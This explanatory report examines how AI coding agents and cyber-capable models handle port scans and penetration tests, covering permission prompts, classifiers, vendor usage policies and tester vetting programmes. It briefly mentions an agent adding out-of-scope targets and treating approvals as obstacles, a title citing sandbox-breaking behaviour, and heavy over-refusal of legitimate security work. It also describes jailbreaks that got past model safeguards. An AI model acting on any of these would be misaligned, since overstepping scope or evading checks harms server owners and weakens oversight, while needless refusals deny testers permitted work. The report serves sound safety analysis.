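Administrators of Claude Code can deploy managed settings rather than rely on each employee's choices. No user, project or command-line option can override a managed permission rule. Administrators can also make managed settings the only source of such rules, which cancels any approvals that employees have saved. They can disable both auto mode and the mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic advises using that last mode only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine where Claude Code can't cause damage.

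OpenAI says it requires Codex to run in one of two sandboxed modes when its own staff use it. A managed network policy allows the destinations the company expects, blocks those it doesn't want, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI says it does not run Codex with "open-ended outbound access". A penetration tester at a company with these restrictions would need an exception for almost any scan.

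Logs let an operator reconstruct what an agent did, but they don't prevent it from acting. *Running Codex Safely*, a summary of OpenAI's practice by the software company Context Studios, lists prompts, tool calls, results, use of MCP tools and approval decisions among the events Codex can export to a company's monitoring system. If a scan reached the wrong server, that record could help show whether the user named the server, the model added it or a reviewer approved it by mistake. The Kali log alone could not have shown this, because it contained the commands but not the conversation behind them.

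### Checking each action against the agreed scope

None of these controls includes the terms agreed between a tester and a client unless somebody adds them. OpenAI's trusted access programme loosens some safeguards for users it has vetted, but *Cybersecurity checks*, the company's guidance for developers who build on its models, says that "it doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". An approved tester still has to limit what the model's tools can reach.

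OpenAI advises developers of applications that can take sensitive security actions to review every proposed tool call against the approved scope before running it. For example, a tester's client might agree to a scan of two web servers but exclude the payroll database on the same network. If the assistant finds the database's address while scanning the servers and proposes to scan it too, the review should catch this before the scan runs.

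Under OpenAI's advice, the application compares the address with the approved list and denies the call. If the assistant proposed a risky change to one of the web servers, or an action that the agreement didn't clearly cover, the application would pause until a person decided. If the review software stopped working, nothing would run, which engineers call failing closed. In May 2026, Claude Code by default ran commands anyway when its sandbox could not start.

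OpenAI also tells developers to keep audit logs and to enforce network limits independently of the review. In the example, a firewall between the tester's machine and the payroll database would block the scan even if the reviewer approved it by mistake. A firewall filters traffic by address and port, so it suits port scans much better than a list of domain names does.

The review is easier with a dedicated scanning tool, which can take the target as a separate input that software can compare with a list. A general terminal accepts any command, and the target may be somewhere inside a script. An operator who wants reliable checks therefore has a reason to give the model a few narrow tools instead of a command line, although this makes the assistant less useful to a tester who needs to improvise.

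OpenAI keeps this review separate from its own safeguards, which check for signs of suspicious activity. A request that passes those safeguards may still be outside the scope set in the client's agreement, because OpenAI has no copy of it.

### Approval fatigue

The main objection to permission prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and attributes it to how often users have to click "approve". At the time, users approved 93% of prompts. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber took the figure as an admission that human review was not a meaningful check. By August 2026 the approval rate had reached 97%.

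Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic itself says, and a careful reviewer would have approved those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A test with commands known to be dangerous is much stronger evidence. According to Anthropic's figures, as reported by Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

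Both vendors now answer the objection by taking most of these decisions away from the user. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most of its subscription plans. OpenAI offers Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI argues that the main agent judges its own requests poorly because it is trained to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The second agent only decides whether the action should run, based on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

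Sandboxes also reduce permission prompts, since the software can run harmless commands inside them without asking. Anthropic describes them as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Port scanning is harder to sandbox because it needs network access, which is much of what a sandbox is meant to restrict.

The evidence on dangerous commands favors the vendors. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053, while the human testers missed 910. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it also reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. Still, a gap that large is hard to dismiss. The classifier's advantage is probably smaller on port scans, which look the same with or without the owner's permission.

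Anthropic lets organisations give the auto mode classifier a list of infrastructure they trust, which should help it distinguish their own servers from a stranger's. But a company may trust its payroll database and still not want anyone to scan it, so the list can't replace a scope that specifies which systems may be scanned.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and Hyrax infers that developers read the plans and click through the prompts. Plans may also need more correction. If Hyrax is right, a penetration tester's review is most useful when it covers the list of targets before the work starts. Software can then compare each scan with that list and interrupt the tester only when a target or an action is in doubt.

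## What providers' rules say about scanning and attack requests

Even after a penetration tester has settled the targets and approved the plan, the model's provider may restrict the scan. Providers publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with their products, and safeguard documentation, which describes the requests their filters are meant to block. Customers who break a usage policy can lose their accounts. Both kinds of document describe what providers intend, so they are poor evidence of how often the products behave as described. They also don't match each other, because the filters block a good deal of work that the policies allow.

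### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists what users may not do to a system without authorisation, including finding or exploiting its vulnerabilities, gaining access to it and bypassing its security controls. The list also includes malware and denial-of-service attacks. Security research and testing are exempt if the work is legal and users either own or operate the system, have its owner's authorisation, or stay within the scope of an authorised bug bounty programme, in which an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws.

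The list doesn't mention port scans. The closest item is the ban on discovering vulnerabilities, but a port scan doesn't identify any. Port scanning a stranger's server and doing nothing further may therefore be within the policy, as long as the scan is legal, but running a vulnerability scanner against the same server without permission clearly breaches it.

*Trusted Access for Cyber*, an OpenAI help page from when GPT-5.5 was the default model, sets out the company's Cyber Abuse Policy. The policy forbids customers to use OpenAI's services to facilitate "cyber abuse", meaning the compromise of an information system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. This includes dual-use activities if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation, or exceeds the authorisation granted.

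In the earlier example, a client agrees to a scan of two web servers but excludes the payroll database. A tester who scans the database exceeds the authorisation, however good the reason. A curious stranger who scans the web servers has no authorisation. An employee who has permission to scan them but wants the results for blackmail does not meet the requirement on intent.

That reading assumes that a port scan counts as a dual-use cyber activity. OpenAI's documents suggest that it does, but they don't settle the question. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about the older GPT-5.3-Codex, lists "high-scale scanning" as dual-use, alongside penetration testing and malware analysis. It doesn't specify how many computers make a scan high-scale, but one server presumably isn't enough. A port scan also compromises nothing on its own, so one unauthorised scan is a grey area under both companies' policies.

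Anthropic also holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools. If Claude Code adds a stranger's server to a vulnerability scan, the user is still responsible, even though they didn't choose that target.

### Anthropic's four categories

Claude Fable is Anthropic's most capable model for general use. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for customers Anthropic has vetted. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026 after a suspension, it published a detailed list of what the model's safety classifiers should and shouldn't block. The table gives the list's four categories with some of the examples.

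| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, denial of service, hiding from security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits, password attacks, spreading through a network after breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
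| Low-risk dual use | Scanning or enumerating publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Network administration, firewall configuration, log analysis, fixing known flaws, education | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders also use. Anthropic accepts, for example, that defenders regularly practise evading security software, but it thinks attackers gain far more from help with this. It also acknowledges that the high-risk category covers most of a penetration tester's daily work. The Usage Policy allows authorised penetration tests, but Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block them, so it tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

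Anthropic classifies scanning as open source intelligence, the gathering of information from public sources, alongside tasks such as dark web research. Port scans fit this category only loosely because, unlike a lookup in a public database, they send traffic to the target. Anthropic says it does not consider the low-risk category "highly concerning".

The description covers only publicly accessible systems, so it doesn't fit a scan of, for example, a printer behind an office firewall. Scanning a power station's control system as part of a security assessment would probably count as high-risk, because Anthropic lists assessments of industrial control systems in that category.

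### Five requests and where they fall

The next table sorts five plain requests into Anthropic's categories. Anthropic names three of the requests more or less directly, and the other two placements are inferences from its examples.

| Request | Category | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what a port scan does | Benign | Inference: Anthropic lists education and widely known security practices |
| Port scan the printers on the user's own office network | Benign or low-risk dual use | Inference: the task is both network administration and scanning |
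| Port scan a company's public web server | Low-risk dual use | Named by Anthropic |
| Carry out a penetration test for a client | High-risk dual use | Named by Anthropic |
| Write ransomware | Prohibited | Named by Anthropic |

The printer scan is the hardest request to classify because it is a routine task for whoever runs the office network, but an intruder who has just got into that network might word the request the same way.

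A request belongs in the same row whether or not the person has permission. For example, a request to scan the company's web server is low-risk whether it comes from the company's own administrator or a stranger. Anthropic says context can change whether the classifiers should allow a dual-use request, but it doesn't specify what context would be enough.

The categories also conflate the subject of a request with its danger. A port scan of one server and a scan of a million servers both count as scanning publicly accessible systems, although the second is much more useful to someone looking for victims.

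### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it believes are harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that classifiers make mistakes, so some harmful requests would get through if the classifiers triggered exactly where harmful requests begin. Anthropic therefore sets them to trigger earlier, which also blocks requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls this extra band the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, so low-risk requests such as port scans are often blocked.

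The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unblock requests inside the margin without unblocking the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as this kind.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and then added to the safeguards. It released the model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

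Anthropic found in its tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it concluded that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

Fable's blocks affect some users more than others. SecurityWeek reported from early data that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no blocks that caused a fallback to a weaker model. That figure covers every subject, and most people don't ask about security, so a penetration tester would probably be blocked far more often. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, says Fable can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks but that users "should expect high fallback rates".

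Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 is more precise, because they are the same model apart from the safeguards. The software blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards in a footnote, although the affected tasks had nothing to do with security. Port scans are also command-line work, and they look much more like an attack than most of the benchmark's tasks do.

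Anthropic's billing rules also imply that its cyber classifiers have a higher false positive rate than its biology classifiers. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, but only in the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, so those early blocks are free.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi defended accepting some false alarms from Fable. Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, thezvi argued, so the realistic alternative is using the weaker Claude Opus all the time. This argument works well for a general user who is occasionally blocked, but less well for a penetration tester, who may end up with Opus for much of the working day anyway.

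Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, suggests that the company worries little about scanning itself. The scale first measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If it adds nothing, the grading stops at the lowest level. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

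A jailbreak that only got Fable to run a port scan would presumably score zero as well, because Nmap does this for free. The reason to block scans is therefore that the classifiers can't reliably distinguish them from more dangerous requests.

### Whether the categories still apply to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model keeps strong cybersecurity safeguards. The top two categories appear to still apply. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit generation.

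There is less evidence on scanning. On its current help page, Anthropic says the checks target offensive techniques "such as building exploits, malware, or attack tooling", and doesn't mention port scans or repeat the four categories. The July list is still the most detailed guide to what Anthropic intends, but the company warned when it published the list that the classifiers might change.

Anthropic has since relaxed at least one restriction. With Fable 5, it tried to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the 5.1 models, says Fable 5.1's safeguards target the same risky dual-use exchanges as before but allow everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code. This helps a programmer who is reviewing an application, but not someone who wants to probe a live server.

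The safety margin probably causes fewer problems than it used to. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right, most of the 60 eliminated blocks were false alarms. The figure isn't broken down by type of request, so blocks on port scans may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

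### What happens to a request that looks dangerous

Both companies use several layers of defence, and a request can get past one layer and fail at the next. For example, an administrator might ask an assistant to port scan a server, check the open services for weaknesses and then try to break in.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous ones. The administrator's request isn't clearly malicious, so the model may well agree to it. If it refuses, it does so in its reply, which may look no different from any other answer.

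Anthropic's safety classifiers review every request to Fable along with everything else the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a block. If the administrator had only wanted help with a log file that contained an attacker's code, the classifiers might have blocked that too, even though log analysis is in the benign category. The classifiers can also cut off a response halfway through.

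OpenAI's guidance on GPT-5.6 also describes additional automated checks that delay responses. A single risky request can trigger one, and so can a high volume of recent requests that OpenAI's systems flag as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks may temporarily apply to everything the account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned to apply them across Codex and ChatGPT together, so security work in Codex could delay answers to unrelated questions in ChatGPT. The period has no fixed end date because new activity can extend it.

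When GPT-5.3-Codex was its newest coding model, OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with checks on individual requests in most cases.

If Fable's classifiers block the administrator's request, the Claude apps normally pass it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off this fallback, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. OpenAI used to reroute suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2 automatically. With GPT-5.6, it may let the user choose to retry on Luna, a faster and less capable version, where OpenAI's usage policies still apply.

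Falling back from Fable to Opus 4.8 may make little difference to the result of a port scan on its own. Even the older Sonnet 4.5 ran one in the Kali Linux demonstration. In an earlier version of its help page on Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic said their safeguards blocked two categories, prohibited use and high-risk dual use. Fable might therefore block the administrator's scan as a precaution, and Opus 4.8 would then run it. Opus would probably block the attempt to break in.

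Handing work to a weaker model has its own risk. paddo points out that every successful attack in the tests from Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models ran on the fallback model.

Products show a final block in different ways. Codex displays "This content can't be shown". Developers who use OpenAI's API may receive an error with the code "cyber_policy", sometimes in the middle of a response. Anthropic's API returns the usual HTTP success code with a stop reason. A program that checks only for error codes could treat a blocked request as completed, so a scanning tool built that way might report a scan that never started.

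As a last safeguard, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its API models with the highest cyber ratings if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Its guidance for developers mentions a seven-day period, and customers who need access back sooner can contact support. Suppose a software company serves 200 customers through one OpenAI account, and one of them keeps trying to attack other people's servers. If the company hasn't given OpenAI a separate identifier for each customer, all 200 may lose access. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the offender, after warnings and human review.

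Under its Usage Policy, Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate it, but the policy doesn't give a fixed period. Anthropic also forbids users from intentionally bypassing its safeguards without its permission, so a tester who tricks the filters could lose an account even with a client's full consent. The approved route is to apply for vetting, since both companies relax some cyber safeguards for users they have checked.

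### Judging the request or the person making it

The usage policies depend mostly on permission, which the classifiers can't verify. One response is to ignore what users say about themselves, which *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, February 2026) argues for. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute partly funded the research.

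In Linder and colleagues' main example, three leading models each received two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that probably contained passwords, download them, and erase the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening text. All three models refused one request and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues count this as a failure because the actions were identical and would have done the same damage.

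They propose rating each request on five dimensions. Security experts wrote prompts and rated them, ignoring any stated purpose. Whenever two similar prompts seemed to deserve different treatment but received the same ratings, the team revised the definitions. The table shows how the experts rated the password request. The last column is an inference about how a port scan of one public server would compare.

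| Dimension | What it measures | Password request | Port scan (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful | Minimal |
| Offensive Risk | Expected harm if the user is malicious | Moderate | Negligible or low |
| Technical Complexity | The expertise shown in the model's work | Low to moderate | Low |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited | Moderate |
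| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make similar requests | Low | High |

The first dimension can be understood as a series of steps. Checking a program for typing errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for security flaws contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to exploit them. Writing the exploit contributes meaningfully, and finding victims and running the exploit against them comes close to automating the whole attack.

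Linder and colleagues use the ratings to make two estimates. The first is how much a single answer would help an attacker, which depends on how much harm the attack could do and how much the model's help raises its chance of success. That help matters most when the work is difficult and the model does a large share of it. The second is the value to defenders, summed across all users, so a modest benefit can add up to a large one if thousands of people ask for it. They treat the two differently because a few skilled attackers cause most of the harm, while the benefits are spread across many ordinary users.

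A company then decides how much risk to accept. In the strictest example policy, the model answers only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. Based on the inferred ratings, a port scan of one server would be allowed. The password request would be refused because its risk is too high, regardless of its defensive benefit.

The approach can distinguish between requests that a list of topics would treat the same way. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical questions about making software run automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE's catalogue puts both under the same technique. But Windows users often have innocent reasons to ask, and antivirus software would probably catch any abuse. The Cisco request is rarer, takes more expertise, and concerns a device on which malicious software is harder to detect. The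 same reasoning would distinguish a scan of one server from a scan of a million, since Offensive Risk includes the potential scale of an attack.

Linder and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Human experts assigned the ratings, but a product that answers millions of requests would need software to do it. The experts sometimes disagreed, for instance on how much expertise it takes to extract data from the file where Windows networks store passwords. Ratings of how often honest users make a request are highly subjective, and the paper recommends replacing them with real usage data.

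A more serious problem for scanning is that the framework rates each request on its own. An attacker can split an operation into small steps that each look harmless, often starting with a port scan. The framework would rate that scan the same way even if the user's next message asked for an exploit. Linder and colleagues say a provider would need other controls that assess requests together.

The framework also doesn't distinguish helping with a task from carrying it out, so it might give the same ratings to a model that writes a scan command for the user and one that runs the scan itself. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction, and note that some organisations may want to allow assistance but prohibit execution.

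Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of high-risk work. In its account of the four categories, it says that legitimate and harmful cases differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. This is hard to dispute, because a hired tester and a criminal can ask for the same exploit, and a provider that judges only the technical content must either refuse both or help both.

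But context is useful only if the provider can check it. If claiming a client's permission is enough to change the assistant's answer, attackers will learn to claim it. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, which gives some support to Irregular's distrust of stated purposes.

Stated intent is more reliable when it counts against the user, because attackers have every reason to say they are authorised, while honest testers have no reason to say they plan to steal something. Anthropic applies this reasoning in its *Cyber Verification Program*, a vetting scheme that prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, even from the most trusted customers. By the same reasoning, if one of the paired requests had an openly malicious opening, the models were right to refuse it. Their mistake was to carry out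 the other request, because the work itself was no safer.

The two positions overlap, because Linder and colleagues also suggest giving more access to users whose identity a provider has verified. They think their ratings could set the limits for each level of access. The content of a request would then determine how much proof the user must provide. A user might need none to request a port scan of one public server, but would need evidence from outside the conversation to request a working exploit.

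## How providers check who is asking and what they may test

An assistant can't tell from a request alone whether it comes from a hired tester, so OpenAI and Anthropic vet some users outside the conversation and loosen their cyber safeguards for those who pass. The terms and help pages for these schemes list what applicants must supply and what approval permits, but they are poor evidence of how carefully anyone reviews the applications. Both companies check who the tester is, but neither describes checking whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a scan.

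### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the scheme as an "identity and trust-based framework". The company acknowledged that blocks meant for attackers had long hindered legitimate work. Vetted users still weren't allowed to steal data, create malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

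The scheme is now called Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI added Daybreak Blue, a tier for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. The change came after many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

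Blue and Red loosen different safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the separate filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still refused some work because of its training, including penetration tests of production systems, the live systems an organisation depends on. OpenAI trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and offered it only through Red.

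OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. Blue would therefore have helped a penetration tester very little with these requests, because the model itself refused nearly everything the filters no longer blocked. The requests were much more aggressive than a port scan, so the results don't show how often either tier would allow one.

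SiliconANGLE reported that customers can't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to find weak points in production systems. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol refuses this work and presents GPT-5.6-Cyber as the solution, so SiliconANGLE probably confused the two models.

The August description of Blue is also out of date for newer models. The table shows what OpenAI listed at the end of November 2026. "Standard" means the same safeguards that apply to any other customer.

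| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
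| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few have Red as an exception. An independent researcher can therefore use GPT-6.2 Astra, but usually with the same safeguards as everyone else.

Approval has no effect until Daybreak is switched on. In an organisation, an administrator first enables it for particular users or projects. Codex then has a Daybreak toggle, which is off by default. A refusal in an approved account may therefore come from the wrong workspace, the wrong model or a forgotten toggle rather than a decision about the work. OpenAI warns that even with the toggle on, its systems may block a request that looks high-risk or too ambiguous, or the model may decline it.

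### What OpenAI asks of applicants

Individuals must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and verify their identity. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves at login that its holder is present. OpenAI checks the key's model using signed data the key sends during registration, and it doesn't accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. The account's other security settings disable passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. In August OpenAI said it would require hardware keys from 1 September, but it later gave existing users until 1 October.

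An organisation's administrator applies on behalf of its staff. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, the work it plans to do and the workspace it will use. OpenAI requires "stronger verification" for Red, but publishes much less than Anthropic about what evidence would be enough. On the application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one.

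To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, an organisation must also have its outbound IP address, the one from which it contacts OpenAI, on an allowlist. This makes a stolen credential harder to use from elsewhere, but it doesn't restrict which addresses the organisation may scan.

OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but it limits Daybreak to internal use and bars it from "customer-facing workflows". A penetration tester who scans a client's server and delivers a written report seems to comply with the authorisation rule, since the client never uses the model. It is less clear whether the job counts as a customer-facing workflow. OpenAI refers companies with externally facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program, so a consultancy would be wise to ask OpenAI before relying on its own interpretation.

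### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with two separate schemes. Project Glasswing gave access to Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. It started in April 2026 with about 50 members, and Anthropic later announced an expansion to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The original Cyber Verification Program (CVP) gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, and all teams got the same level of access.

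Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the CVP would have three tiers, all with access to Mythos. The table summarises Anthropic's published rules for the tiers as of the beginning of December.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
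| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier still prohibits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage, among other things. Claude should refuse an approved penetration tester who asks it to knock a client's server offline, even if the client wants to know whether the server would withstand an attack.

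Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does offensive work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or with credit for a recent entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without either must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and produce a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. This leaves out many freelancers, because they can't apply for Red Team as individuals and a one-person company can't meet the requirement for two testers.

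Applicants must also formally declare that they have certain security controls. For Defense, they must use multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) and replace their API keys (the secret codes that let programs use Claude) every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense will also require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived API keys. Red Team already requires phishing-resistant logins, as well as staff background checks, devices controlled by the organisation, and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

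Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government. The applicant has to show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and explain what work it needs to do that Red Team access doesn't allow. Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part, or whether the government can veto an application. Existing Glasswing members, who went through an earlier process, move into this tier without a new approval for the models they already use.

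Approval covers an organisation's own systems by default. A firm that works for clients needs a second approval for each service. Anthropic uses the term "managed service" for work in which the firm's staff operate Claude and check the results, and the client receives only the finished work. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for some defensive products, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

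### Whether a port scan needs a tier

Neither company says users must be vetted to run a port scan. OpenAI counts "test environment scanning" as ordinary application security work, which customers can do with standard safeguards, and it puts penetration testing under Red. It doesn't mention port scans of a client's live web server, which fall somewhere between the two.

Anthropic doesn't list port scanning in any of its three tiers either, but it advises people to apply if Claude blocks their security work. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the original CVP unblocked work that the company calls high-risk dual use. Anthropic puts scans of public systems in its low-risk category, so the original vetting wasn't designed for them.

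Someone doing legitimate work may still need a tier because safeguards can block it by mistake. Anthropic says the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". The scan in January's Kali Linux demonstration needed no vetting, since it was run from a free account and free accounts can't join the CVP. But it used Sonnet 4.5, an older model. Anyone who wants to go beyond a port scan and exploit what it finds will probably need Red or Red Team access.

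A tier also doesn't provide a network route to the target, although OpenAI lists a hosted command line and MCP among the tools that Daybreak Blue supports. For safety, OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run security work without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. This advice suits malware analysis well, but a tester hired to scan a public web server can't follow it literally and would need a narrow exception for that server.

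### A verified tester and an unverified target

Verifying a user's identity does not show that they have permission to test a target. A passport can establish that the person asking for a scan is Maria, and a business register can establish that her employer exists, but neither shows that the company whose server she wants to scan has agreed. The table compares what each provider checks.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
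|---|---|---|
| Who is the person? | Verifies individual applicants | Checks photo ID and may ask for a selfie |
| Is the organisation genuine? | Reviews its application | Checks registration details |
| Does it do this kind of work? | May ask about its capabilities and plans | Asks Red Team applicants for outside evidence |
| Are its accounts secure? | Checks individuals' hardware keys; has separate rules for organisations | Relies mostly on a declaration, but enforces some API key rules in software |
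| Does it get permission for its tests? | Leaves this to the user | Asks in-house and government red teams for a general confirmation |
| May it scan this address today? | Leaves this to the user | Leaves this to the user |

Anthropic comes closest to checking which systems will be tested. It requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. This is a general promise about how the team works, not permission for a particular job. Oddly, Anthropic doesn't list the same confirmation among the evidence it wants from penetration testing firms, which mostly attack other people's systems, though its Usage Policy still requires these firms to have permission. Specialized applicants have to show authority over a type of system, which goes further but still doesn't require them to list addresses.

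Neither provider checks each target, for good reasons. Permission may last a weekend, exclude one machine, or require the consent of a hosting company as well as the client. For every job, a provider would have to read the agreement and confirm that the person who signed it had the authority to do so. It would also collect a list of which organisations were about to be tested and when, which would be useful to attackers. But without these checks, a vetted tester can use the same access against a client or an organisation that hasn't agreed to be tested.

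### One tester from application to scan

Suppose Maria works for a small penetration testing firm and wants to use Claude for the job described earlier, in which a client agrees to a scan of two web servers but excludes its payroll database.

1. The firm's administrator applies for Red Team access. Anthropic checks the business and looks at the certificates and the evidence of past work.
2. The firm declares that it has the required security controls, including background checks. Anthropic relies on this declaration for most of them.
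3. The firm applies separately to use Claude for clients. It names a company officer who signs off on the service, and Anthropic reviews how the service runs.
4. The administrator adds Maria to the group with Red Team access. Anthropic limits the number of seats, but the firm decides who on its testing team gets one.
5. The client signs the agreement. Nothing in Anthropic's published requirements asks to see it.
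6. Maria asks Claude to scan the two servers. Claude may still refuse, or Anthropic's classifiers may block the request, since approval reduces blocks but doesn't eliminate them.
7. The scanner sends its traffic to the addresses in the tool call. No check by Anthropic compares them with the agreement.

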